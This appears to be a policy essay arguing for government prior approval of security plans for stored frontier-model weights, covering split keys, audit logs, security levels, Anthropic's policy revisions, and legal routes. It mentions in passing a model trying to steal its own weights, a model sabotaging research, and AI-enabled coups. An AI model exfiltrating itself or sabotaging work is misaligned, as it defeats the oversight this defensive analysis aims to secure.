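Thiergart and colleagues sort a developer's staff into five levels of sensitivity, with custodians of the weights at the top. Under their plan, everyone fills in a private version of the US government's security clearance form. The company also interviews people in the top two levels and their references, and rescreens the custodians every 13 months. They concede that private vetting has limits and that companies may need the government's help, which should be practical for a list of 12.

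The plan also borrows a rule from laboratories, whose staff must immediately report the loss of any computer or drive holding information that could help someone gain access to an agent. Under the plan, this would include a laptop containing the store's alarm codes.

### Storage and the split key

> Part 4. The encrypted drives stay in a safe, in a room with no network connection and no wireless devices. Nobody enters alone. The key exists only as five shares, on separate hardware devices kept away from both stores. Any three shares are enough to rebuild the key.

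A thief who steals an encrypted drive without the key gets 2 terabytes of useless data. Splitting the key among several employees prevents any one of them from decrypting the file. The usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, encodes the key in a curve.

Suppose the key is 7. The developer chooses a random curve that has the value 7 at x = 0, such as

y = 7 + 3x + 2x²

and gives each key holder one point on it. The values at x = 1 to 5 are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Three points are enough to work out a curve of this type. The first three holders, for example, can recover the key as

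3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7.

Two points are not enough to find the key, because for every possible key, some curve of this type passes through both points. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps round like a clock, so two shares reveal nothing about the key.

Thiergart and colleagues require two people, including at least one top-level custodian, to authorise sensitive operations on weights, and suggest splitting keys as one way to enforce this. The hypothetical plan requires three people, because a frozen file rarely needs decrypting and the added inconvenience is small. The key holders should come from different departments, so they are less likely to be friends or share a manager.

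Stealing a usable copy by following the plan's own procedures would take at least five insiders, two to enter the store and three to supply key shares. But a thief could copy an encrypted drive and wait years for a chance to get the key, so the drives need protection too. The plan bases its alarm rules on those for American rooms that hold secret intelligence. Those rules require guards to arrive within 15 minutes if the material is in an approved safe, or within 5 if it is stored in the open. The plan uses the 15-minute limit for ordinary storage and the 5-minute limit whenever the safe is open.

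### The log

> Part 5. The device that combines the key shares records every attempt to use it, with the names, time and purpose. Custodians record every opening of a safe and every copy of an encrypted drive. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. The developer sends the newest hash to the regulator the same day and keeps the log for ten years after it deletes the file.

Linking the entries by hash makes the log hard to rewrite. If someone altered an entry from last year to hide a decryption, the hashes of all later entries would change and no longer match those the regulator had received. The method cannot detect an entry that was false from the start, or a copy that someone made without using the device.

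In an ordinary year the log might contain 24 routine checks and two drive replacements, so the official could account for every entry. A model in daily use would produce far too many entries for that. The plan requires the log to be kept much longer than the three years for which laboratories keep their records, because a stolen file does not decay and investigators may need the log if a copy appears years after the theft.

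### Unfreezing

> Part 6. To decrypt, run or train the model, the developer must apply in writing. The application must state the purpose, why another model will not do, who will take part, which machines they will use, how long the work will take and what information will leave the room. The regulator may set conditions. If it does not answer within 30 days, the application is denied. Approval to run the model does not cover training it.

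This part copies the rule on restricted experiments and adds a deadline, which that rule lacks.

For example, researchers elsewhere might discover a technique that makes similar models much better at hacking, and the developer might want to know how it would affect the frozen model. The developer applies to run the model for 72 hours on isolated computers inside one of the stores. The regulator approves the run subject to two conditions that Thiergart and colleagues set for any computer with direct access to weights. The computers may run only tested and digitally signed software, and their hardware must limit how fast data can leave. At the end, the developer erases the decrypted copy in front of an inspector.

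With an outbound limit of 1 megabit a second, about 32 gigabytes could leave in 72 hours, less than 2% of the file. The limit protects the weights but does not prevent distillation, since 32 gigabytes can hold more than 5 million answers of 1,000 words. The approval should therefore also limit the number of questions and require the answers to be kept under guard.

The plan does not let the developer unfreeze the model first and explain afterwards. Reactor operators need to be able to act first in emergencies like a fire, but a stored file does not become more dangerous if nobody touches it. The regulator could grant a short exemption in exceptional cases, for instance if criminals were using a stolen copy and defenders needed to study the original. Similarly, under the select agent rules, the health department can exempt a holder for 30 days in an agricultural emergency and extend the exemption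 once.

### Why freezing makes approval practical

A frozen file never changes, so the regulator can approve one plan and expect it to fit for years. The file has no customers, and only 12 people have access to it. Prior approval would be hard to apply to a model that customers use every day, because its engineers constantly change the software around it and many people need some form of access. RAND notes that companies usually need to keep their models available online, which limits how far they can isolate them.

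Delay also does less harm when a model is frozen. If a model earned $1 million a day and had to stay offline for 30 days while the regulator considered a change, the developer would lose $30 million. For a frozen model, the same wait would usually postpone some research by a month. That might still hurt a developer in a close race if the frozen model was its best, but a model whose developer wants to use the file every month is not really frozen.

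Freezing also avoids some problems that nobody has solved. Thiergart and colleagues list three main open questions about protecting weights from the most capable governments:

- whether private companies can vet their staff well enough;
- whether anyone can reliably detect malicious data before it enters an AI system;
- whether long-distance network links can be secure enough.

A frozen model takes in no data and needs no network links or specially secured AI chips, which leaves only the staff vetting. A developer could therefore probably protect a frozen model to a very high standard years before it could protect one in training, although building the rooms and clearing the staff would still take time.

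### When the model runs or trains

Several parts of the plan stop working once the model is in regular use. The weights have to be readable in the chips' memory all day, so requiring three people to approve the start each morning would do little to stop a theft later that day. The list of people with access would have to include everyone who could send the model a question, and the room could no longer be offline.

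The hash still works while the model runs, because answering questions doesn't change the weights. Training changes them at every step, and developers save copies along the way in case something fails. A run that saved a copy every three hours for 90 days would produce 720 different files. A regulator could not sensibly approve 720 amendments, so it would have to register the training run and everything it produced.

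Some protections still apply when the weights are running. Thiergart and colleagues would keep weights that are in use inside a "weight enclave", a small network in one building that is separate from the developer's other systems. The outbound limit and the rule about signed software apply there too. But chips that can protect weights from the computers around them, or from someone with physical access, are not yet fully developed. Makers of commercial chips do not claim that their chips resist physical attacks.

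### RAND's security levels

The plan also needs to specify which attackers it must stop. RAND's 2024 report offers a five-level scale for this.

| Security level | Attackers it should probably stop |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the weights are a top priority |

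RAND interviewed 32 experts for its report, including government security specialists and staff at AI companies. The report identifies 38 ways to steal weights and estimates which attackers could use each, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a parallel scale for the methods developers use to build models, with 44 ways to steal those methods.

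A security level could give every developer the same attacker to plan against, as a design basis threat does for reactor operators. The hypothetical plan uses SL5 so that it covers attacks by foreign intelligence services.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is the most detailed 2026 work on that level. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. The draft describes the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people working for years with up to $1 billion. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1, from March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It leaves measures against a model that tries to steal its own weights to later versions, and doesn't specify how low the outbound limit should be.

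An inspector therefore would not know what to check if a regulator only required a developer to "meet SL5". The regulator could name the SL5 attacker in the plan and list the measures from version 0.1 that apply to a stored file. If a later version was weaker, the developer would need approval before switching to it.

There is support for more work of this kind. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, calls for a national effort to reach the highest security level. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts what mattered most for AI security. Ways to audit AI companies ranked seventh, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security audits and helped design the study. The authors disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether it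 influenced the recommendations. Either way, a regulator starting now would have to develop much of its own inspection method.

### What developers say they meet

Developers' public statements mostly describe what their security should achieve. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, aiming to stop most attackers, including organised criminals, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable state operations. This target is roughly SL3 without some of the protection against insiders.

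Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 uses RAND's levels. It recommends different levels for models that reach different dangerous capability thresholds, up to SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. These recommendations don't describe the company's present security. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists security controls for its more dangerous models but doesn't assign them a RAND level.

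Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but the draft says contributors do not necessarily endorse it. The task force set a target of 2028 or 2029, which implies that it doesn't think developers meet SL5 yet.

These company statements date from the first half of 2025, and developers revise such documents often, so an applicant should have to state the security level it meets on the day it applies. It should also have to give evidence for the particular store that holds the weights, because a company could run an SL3 network and still keep one frozen file in an SL5 room.

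### A screening test for changes

The plan will need changes even if the file does not. The three questions in NRC's *Generic Letter 95-08* (1995) are a good starting point for deciding which changes need approval first, although the NRC has since withdrawn both that letter and NRC's *Generic Letter 95-08, Revision 1* (2014). Reactor licensees can instead use a method from their trade association, which the NRC endorsed in 2012. An adapted test for frozen weights could ask:

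1. Does the change alter the registered file, the sites, the permitted activities, the official or deputy, the number of key shares or the number needed to decrypt?
2. Would it make theft easier in any other way than under the approved plan, for example by removing an alarm, even if the developer strengthened something else?
3. Would more than 15 people be able to obtain or decrypt the file?

The third limit is a quarter above the approved 12, which leaves room for illness and handovers. Each extra person still needs individual clearance. If the answer to any question is yes, the developer must ask before making the change. Otherwise it can make the change and report it within seven days.

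Unlike the NRC's test for reactors, this one compares the new plan with the one the regulator approved, so the developer can remove measures it added voluntarily without asking the regulator. For example, if it had chosen to raise the number of key holders needed from three to four, it could return to three.

#### Replacing one of the 12

Suppose a new custodian replaces one who leaves, while the file, the sites, the number of key shares and the number of people with access (12) stay the same. The answer to all three questions is no, so the plan doesn't need approval again. The new custodian still needs government clearance before starting.

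Existing rules differ on whether staff changes need prior approval. Under the select agent rules in the eCFR, "other personnel changes" may require an amendment to the certificate before they happen. The Code of Federal Regulations lets a holder of classified nuclear information appoint a new security officer and report it afterwards. The hypothetical plan requires prior approval only when the official or the deputy changes, because one custodian can do much less damage alone.

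Replacing a key holder takes more care, because the person leaving might have kept a copy of their share. Three former key holders with copies from the same curve could rebuild the key. The remaining holders should therefore create new shares from a new curve, which they can do without reassembling the key, and destroy the old ones. Shares from different curves cannot be combined to rebuild the key.

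#### Cutting three approvals to two

The developer now wants to require two key holders instead of three, because three are sometimes hard to find. Under the first question, this change needs prior approval.

Under the NRC's approach, a developer might be able to go from three required approvals to two without asking the regulator first. If the law required only two, as the SL5 draft does, the change would be like cutting a reactor's armed responders from 15 to the minimum of ten, and the developer could argue that two was still enough.

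But the change could make a large difference. Suppose that a thief has a 1% chance each year of bribing, tricking or threatening any one key holder into giving up a share, and that the five cases are independent. The chance of getting enough shares is then

- about 1 in 100,000 a year if the thief needs three;
- about 1 in 1,000 a year if the thief needs two.

The real difference would be smaller if one manager could put pressure on several key holders at once. Even so, the benefit to the developer is modest. If each key holder is away on 10% of days, at least three are available on 99.1% of days and at least two on 99.95%, so the change would save about three days of waiting a year.

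The developer might offer to film every decryption in exchange. The NRC accepted a similar trade in 1995, when it let a camera replace one of the two armed officers at a vehicle gate. But someone watching a gate by camera can send help in time, while a film of an improper decryption may only show how the developer lost the file. Under the test, the developer therefore can't decide alone that one protection makes up for another.

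A plan should limit the total number of key shares as well as set the number required for decryption. If decryption takes three key holders, a thief could target any of 10 groups when there are five holders, and any of 35 when there are seven.

#### Five small changes

Over two years, the developer makes five changes. Each has a reasonable purpose and adds only two or three people.

| Change | People with access | Increase over previous plan | Increase over approved plan |
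| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two custodians for night shifts | 14 | 17% | 17% |
| Three engineers to replace drives | 17 | 21% | 42% |
| Two more administrators | 19 | 12% | 58% |
| Three internal auditors | 22 | 16% | 83% |
| Two building managers | 24 | 9% | 100% |

If the test compared each change only with the previous plan, no change would exceed the limit of a quarter, and the number of people with access would double without the regulator approving any of them. Five increases of up to a quarter could even raise the number from 12 to 33.

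If changes are counted from the approved plan, the first one passes because it brings the total to only 14 people. The second would bring it to 17, so the developer has to ask the regulator. The regulator might well agree to the engineers but suggest that a custodian escort them, in which case they wouldn't need their own access. The regulator should raise the baseline only after reviewing the whole list again, or the number could still gradually rise with its approval.

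For frozen weights, checking the total beforehand is safer than leaving it to inspectors, as the NRC does, because an inspector who finds the problem a year later cannot recover a copied file.

### What to keep, adapt and drop

Most of the licensing features are useful for frozen weights, but many need changes because a file is easy to copy.

| Existing feature | Choice | For frozen weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
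| Three-year certificate for named activities | Keep | Makes the developer reconsider whether it needs the file |
| Approval before replacing the official | Keep | Covers the deputy too |
| Separate approval for restricted experiments | Keep | Covers decrypting, running and training, with a deadline |
| List of agents by name | Adapt | Identify the file by hash and include files made from it |
| One location per certificate | Adapt | Allow a second site as a backup |
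| Access as the ability to gain possession | Adapt | Include key holders and administrators |
| Two routes for changing a plan | Adapt | Count all changes from the approved plan |
| Design basis threat | Adapt | Use RAND's SL5 attacker, including foreign states |
| Minimum quantities | Drop | One complete copy is enough to cause harm |
| Stock counts as a check for theft | Drop | Use the log, since copying leaves the original in place |
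| Emergency departures that the holder approves | Drop | Let the regulator grant short exemptions |

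## Whether prior approval would restrain a company's leaders

Anthropic has left the fullest public record of any AI developer of changing its own security rules, because it keeps old versions of its policy online and explains most changes. That makes it the easiest developer to study, but its rivals may change their rules just as much.

### The insider exclusion of May 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets stricter security for more dangerous models. On May 14, 2025, the company narrowed the range of threats covered by its ASL-3 security standard. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. The previous version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excludes all insiders working for a foreign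 government and all "sophisticated" insiders.

The term "sophisticated" is defined mainly by access rather than skill. It covers anyone who has persistent access to the systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. A "basic" insider has no such access and cannot request it. Anthropic therefore promised robust controls against a marketing employee, for example, but not against most of the people whom the select agent rules would treat as having access. The standard also would not cover a chief executive who could request access.

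Anthropic gave a separate reason for each of the two dangers that the standard addresses. The first danger is that a model could help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic thought this danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any question) than through theft. It thought the few employees able to steal the weights did not change the risk much. The second danger is a model that can do the work of a junior AI researcher. For this one, the company worried about sabotage by the model itself, which does not depend on theft.

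The first reason is incomplete, because one employee could post the file online and give everyone an unguarded model. Anthropic may still be right that very few employees would do this, and it did not necessarily drop its controls on them. In October 2024 it had announced plans to require several people's approval for access to the weights and to end permanent high-level access. The change reduced what the company promised, but outsiders cannot tell whether it also reduced the protection. The timing suggests that Anthropic could not show that it met the old wording before the launch, though the company did not mention the launch in its explanation.

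The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the directors. In its public log, Anthropic described the May 2025 change as a minor revision.

### The February 2026 rewrite

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates the steps the company plans to take regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry. The company no longer promises to follow those recommendations if its rivals do not.

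Anthropic (2026) gave these reasons:

- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick biology tests, but that did not prove they were dangerous, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished.
- The US government had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and had made little progress on AI safety.
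- One company might be unable to meet the highest security levels. RAND had described SL5 as not yet possible and likely to need help from national security agencies.

The company said it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. That is a fair point, because a promise that a company admits is modest does less harm than a strict one with a hidden loophole.

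Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused and the others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its influence. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in some cases, such as when it has clear evidence of being well ahead, or when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. In other cases it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

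The earlier promise was also weaker than it looked. A footnote in version 2.2 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the government to act. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a similar clause about rivals. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, writes in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic could always revise its policy, although readers easily got the impression that it was binding itself.

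The rewrite especially affects stored models. Version 2.2 set conditions for storing a model as well as for releasing one, and Anthropic promised to delete weights that it could not protect well enough. Version 3.4 omits that promise and instead requires Anthropic to publish regular Risk Reports. These need to cover only models in public use and the riskiest of those that its staff use, so the company could leave out a model that nobody runs.

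Anthropic revised the policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026, including five times in 2026. Some revisions added oversight. Since April 2026, for example, the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report. In July, Anthropic decided to share unredacted reports with at least 200 employees rather than with all staff who have regular clearance. This reduces the number of people who could leak a secret, but also the number who could notice that the leaders had skipped a precaution.

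Leaders can also tighten rules. In November 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had raised the security and safety standards it must meet before training its next model. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company delayed the training by at least six weeks, until January, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he could delay the model further if he was not satisfied with progress by January. A later chief executive who disagreed could presumably lower the standards again.

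### Rules that require publication

The main AI rules now in place let a developer weaken its security policy without asking a government first. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is much the same. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send the EU's AI Office an updated framework within five business days of confirming it and record why they changed it. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 provides for internal controls,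 an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but it is voluntary.

### What approval would add

Publication lets outsiders criticise a change, usually once it is too late to stop it. Prior approval would make the leaders explain the change to someone who can refuse it and whose salary does not depend on the company's success. In May 2025, a regulator could have asked Anthropic how many people were able to request access to the weights, and what would stop one of them from posting the file online. The regulator might still have approved the change, perhaps on condition that the number of people stayed below a limit. Executives would drop some proposals rather than put the real reason in writing.

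Approval would also give employees a fixed standard to compare with what the company does. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, but if the leaders change the policy first, there is no breach to report. In a small example from the policy's first year, Anthropic finished one set of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It disclosed the delay, and its new policy extended the interval to six months. The company had a reasonable argument that rushing made the tests worse. Under a licence, though, the late tests would have been a violation, and the company would have had to apply for the longer interval.

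Employees need somewhere to report a chief executive. Version 3.4 of the policy requires that at least one board member receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer, but it has no matching provision for complaints about the chief executive. Nuclear workers can report directly to the NRC, and federal law protects them from retaliation. California protects some AI employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but they can report a breach of an approved plan only if one exists.

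Penalties are harder to design for a frozen model than for a reactor. Shutting down a reactor costs its owner a lot of money, but suspending permission to keep a frozen model costs almost nothing, because the model earns nothing. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which a large developer could earn back in a few hours. A law would therefore need penalties that affect the company's other models or the executives personally. The Atomic Energy Act makes wilful violations a crime, and the threat of prison might deter an executive who could ignore a fine.

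### How a leader could get round approval

A chief executive might never ask for approval. At a reactor, the licensee first judges whether a change needs approval, and the hypothetical plan for frozen weights also leaves some of that judgement to the developer, such as whether moving an alarm would make theft easier. The employee who decides may know what answer the chief executive wants. The plan's fixed triggers are harder for leaders to avoid, since nobody can plausibly claim that cutting the required key holders from three to two is not a change.

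The chief executive could also dismiss a Responsible Official who objected. The government would have to approve a successor, but the company could meanwhile operate under the approved deputy, who might be reluctant to object after seeing the official dismissed for it. A law could require the regulator to consent to the dismissal itself, or at least to interview the official before he or she left.

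Even a regulator with the power to refuse depends on what the company tells it. In 2001 the NRC asked reactor operators to check for cracks in a part of the reactor vessel by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, persuaded the agency to let it wait until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had corroded a football-sized hole in the top of the vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the cooling water. The company later admitted that employees had made false statements to the NRC, and paid $28 million. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency's wish to spare the company money had strongly influenced its decision to allow the delay.

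The most direct method is to give an order. Nuclear and laboratory security plans mainly address intruders and employees who act against the company's wishes. The guard who stops a technician at the door may not stop the person who signs the guard's contract. The hypothetical plan needs three of five key holders to decrypt the file, and all five work for the developer. If each has the same chance, q, of obeying an improper order, and they decide independently, the chance that at least three obey is

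10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

| Chance that each key holder obeys | Chance that the leader gets the key |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.001% |
| 20% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 94% |

Splitting the key works very well against a thief whom most employees would refuse. But if most employees would obey the chief executive, splitting it makes the executive more likely to succeed than if one employee held the whole key. Real key holders would also influence one another. The first refusal might encourage others to refuse, or the first three might obey before anyone thought to object.

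A regulator could close this gap by holding a second key. On the day of the freeze, the developer would encrypt the file twice, once with its own key and once with the regulator's, and erase every other version. The regulator would have neither the drives nor the developer's key, so it could not read the file alone. The chief executive could not read it without the regulator's key, even if every employee obeyed. Britain and the United States used a similar arrangement for the Thor nuclear missiles stationed in England from the late 1950s, which could be launched only with a key from each country's officers. If the regulator lost its key, no one could recover the model, but that risk is tolerable for a model too dangerous to release.

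This protects only the file that the developer registers. A leader could keep a secret copy from before the freeze or have the company train a similar model. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate the work of large research teams, the whole industry adopt controls to stop a company's employees, "up to and including the company’s CEO", from misusing models internally. It does not commit to adopting these controls if other companies do not.

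### The missing uranium at NUMEC

The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC), a private company in Apollo, Pennsylvania, once came under suspicion, as did its president, Zalman Shapiro. Shapiro, a chemist who had worked on the Navy's reactors, founded the company in 1957. NUMEC made reactor fuel and processed weapons-grade uranium that belonged to the government, under a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated the industry before the NRC.

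In 1965 the commission found that the plant had lost about 178 kilograms of uranium-235 since it opened. It attributed about 84 kilograms to known causes, such as waste, but could not clearly explain the other 94 kilograms, which is almost 19 times the amount that now puts a plant in Category I. The Energy Department later gave a total loss of 269 kilograms for the years up to 1968, but that figure may not separate explained from unexplained losses.

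Shapiro had business and personal ties to Israel, which was secretly developing nuclear weapons. Some CIA officials came to believe that the missing uranium had gone there. In September 1968 four Israelis visited the plant. One was Rafael Eitan, an intelligence officer whom the visitors' papers described as a chemist. The visit cannot explain the shortfall, which the commission had discovered three years earlier.

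The commission found no proof of theft, but the company's records were too poor to rule it out. The FBI investigated on and off until around 1980. In 1978 the Government Accountability Office reported that the agencies had not cooperated properly, and that a prompt joint investigation might have settled the matter. Nobody was charged. Shapiro denied any diversion until his death in 2016, and his defenders thought the uranium had ended up in the plant's pipes, floors and waste. In 2009 the NRC said it had found no documents with specific evidence of a diversion but could not conclude that none had occurred.

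The NUMEC case does not show whether prior approval works, because nobody had approved a detailed security plan for the company. In 1965 the government relied largely on making companies pay for the uranium they lost, and NUMEC did pay. The Atomic Energy Commission was also responsible for promoting the nuclear industry, so proof of a theft would have embarrassed it.

The case is more useful for showing how hard it is to get reliable evidence when a company's president is a suspect, because the people who keep the records and answer investigators' questions work for him. The investigators at Apollo at least knew that something was missing. If an AI company's chief executive copied a weights file, nothing would be missing, and the only trace might be an entry in a log kept by his own staff.

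### Whether a regulator would know enough

The NRC can judge a reactor's defences because it has had decades to hire and train specialists. No American agency has licensed AI developers. In *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the Institute for Law and AI concluded that the health department, which shares responsibility for select agents, lacks the resources and technical skill to regulate the most capable models in general. The institute thought the department might be able to regulate models built for tasks such as drug discovery or gene editing.

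The problem is smaller for frozen weights, because an inspector can check a safe, an alarm and a list of key holders without knowing how to train a model. The Defense Department already inspects how thousands of private contractors protect classified information, and some of its inspectors could probably learn the job quickly.

Deciding which models need a licence is harder. Anthropic could not always tell whether its own models had crossed a threshold, and a regulator would have less information about them. In July 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research again, saying it had "proven difficult to operationalize". A regulator that waited for clear proof might not require a licence until long after a model became dangerous, which is another reason to control files before testing them.

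The government could also hire outside experts. Mathur reports that Amodei's November proposal would let licensed private organisations do some of the mandatory testing, and would place independent evaluators inside AI companies. It is hard to find experts who know the field but do not depend on it for their income. Anthropic says that its outside reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for work, and acknowledges that no well-established organisations yet do this kind of review.

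### Competition

A reactor owner does not usually lose customers to a competitor while it waits a month for NRC approval, but AI developers compete more closely. Mathur reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. A 30-day wait for approval would use up a third of a three-month lead.

A licence requirement could reduce the pressure that Anthropic describes, because it would bind every American developer. A chief executive could support strict security without worrying that a domestic rival would save money by ignoring it. The requirement would not bind Chinese developers, however, and American companies would point this out whenever they wanted a rule relaxed.

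Competition would affect decisions about a frozen model mainly when the developer had fallen behind and that model was its best. The developer's leaders would then have a strong reason to decide that the model had been safe all along. They might be right, since new tests can show that earlier fears were unfounded, but a regulator should check the tests before the leaders act on them.

Anthropic's argument about marginal risk, the risk that one company adds to what its rivals already cause, also has some merit, because guarding a frozen model achieves little once a rival has released an equally dangerous one. Under a licence, the developer could present evidence of such a release and ask for lighter rules. At present, a company whose policy allows it to lower its safeguards because of a rival decides for itself whether the rival is dangerous enough to justify doing so.

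### Legal authority

Congress would almost certainly have to pass a new law to require prior approval. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from the Institute for Law and AI, concludes that existing powers cannot support a complete licensing system for AI. The institute wrote the memo while President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was in force. President Trump has since revoked the order, but the memo's analysis of older statutes is still useful.

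The Atomic Energy Act's ban on disclosing nuclear weapons secrets might apply to an advanced model that could work them out from public sources. The Energy Department could then in theory require permits for models that failed certain safety tests. The memo rates this as somewhat unlikely without new legislation. A developer could object on free speech grounds, and the government might struggle to show in advance that the developer had reason to believe its model would be used to harm the United States. The ban also concerns communicating secrets, so it is poorly suited to a company that keeps its model to itself.

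The select agent law requires the health department to prevent terrorists and other criminals from getting listed agents. On a very broad reading, it could cover a model that helps people make those agents. But the department does not seem to read its powers that broadly, and according to the memo, courts would probably reject an attempt to license AI on this basis alone.

Federal contracts offer a narrower route. The president can attach conditions to government purchasing if the conditions have a reasonably close connection to economy and efficiency, and courts have applied this test leniently. An executive order could perhaps require any AI company that sells to the government to keep an approved security plan for its frozen weights. A company could avoid the requirement by giving up its federal contracts, and the next president could cancel the order.

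Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also conclude that Congress would have to act. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency regulates a matter of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher warn that normal rule-making may be too slow for AI, and advise lawmakers to define exactly what right a developer has to build a model and when that right begins, to avoid disputes over due process.

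The free speech objection looks manageable for stored weights. According to the memo, weights control what a computer does and people cannot read them, so they are easier to regulate than software that expresses an idea. The government can already restrict exports of secret commercial software, usually without a serious First Amendment challenge. Mark and Scher agree that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They think a licensing system with proper procedures would probably survive even if courts did protect models.

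The law is not fully settled. The best-known case, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, concerned an academic who wanted to publish an encryption program without an export licence. A federal district court agreed that his software was speech. On appeal, the judges distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine, but the case never produced a binding rule.

Congress could protect a model's weights more easily than the methods used to train it, because a ban on sharing the methods would face a harder legal test. Mark and Scher expect courts to presume that such a ban is unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable danger.

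### A government that wants the model

Prior approval restrains a company only when the government is more cautious than the company, and sometimes it is not. The NRC's 2026 proposal to loosen its security rules began with an order from the president, who had also dismissed one of the agency's commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. A president who wanted AI companies to move faster could put similar pressure on an AI regulator, which might then approve almost anything.

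The government might also want to use the model. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put certain government contracts first, and appears to let him allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. According to the Institute for Law and AI's memo, no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War. A 1934 communications law might let him seize or close some computers in a declared emergency, though nobody has tested that reading in court. According to press reports, the Defense Department threatened in February 2026 to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

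In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research group Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. Past coups needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, or at least to stand aside, and AI systems might one day replace them. They worry about both heads of state and company executives. They also warn that a few people might have exclusive access to abilities such as much better hacking or military planning. A powerful unreleased model would give that kind of access to the few people who could use it.

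Three considerations make a frozen model a less likely tool for a coup. If rivals are only a few months behind, exclusive access does not last long, although the gap could widen if AI began to speed up AI research. Soldiers and police still do most of the physical work of holding power, such as making arrests, which a chatbot cannot do. A company executive planning a coup would also be more likely to use the model already running on the company's servers than one in a safe. These considerations are weaker if the frozen model is the most capable model that anyone has.

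Tight security can increase this danger as well as reduce it. If only 12 people can obtain or decrypt a file, only a few may know that someone has decrypted it. Licensing would also give the government more influence over private models, so a plan would need to protect the public from the government as well as from executives.

The two-key arrangement helps because neither the company nor the regulator could decrypt the file alone. A president who ordered the regulator to hand over its key would still need the company's key holders, and a chief executive who ordered those key holders to cooperate would still need the regulator. Congress could also require the regulator to notify congressional committees and an inspector general within a day of using its key, even for classified purposes. If the president and the chief executive both wanted the file decrypted, they could still get both keys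 unless enough of the company's key holders refused.
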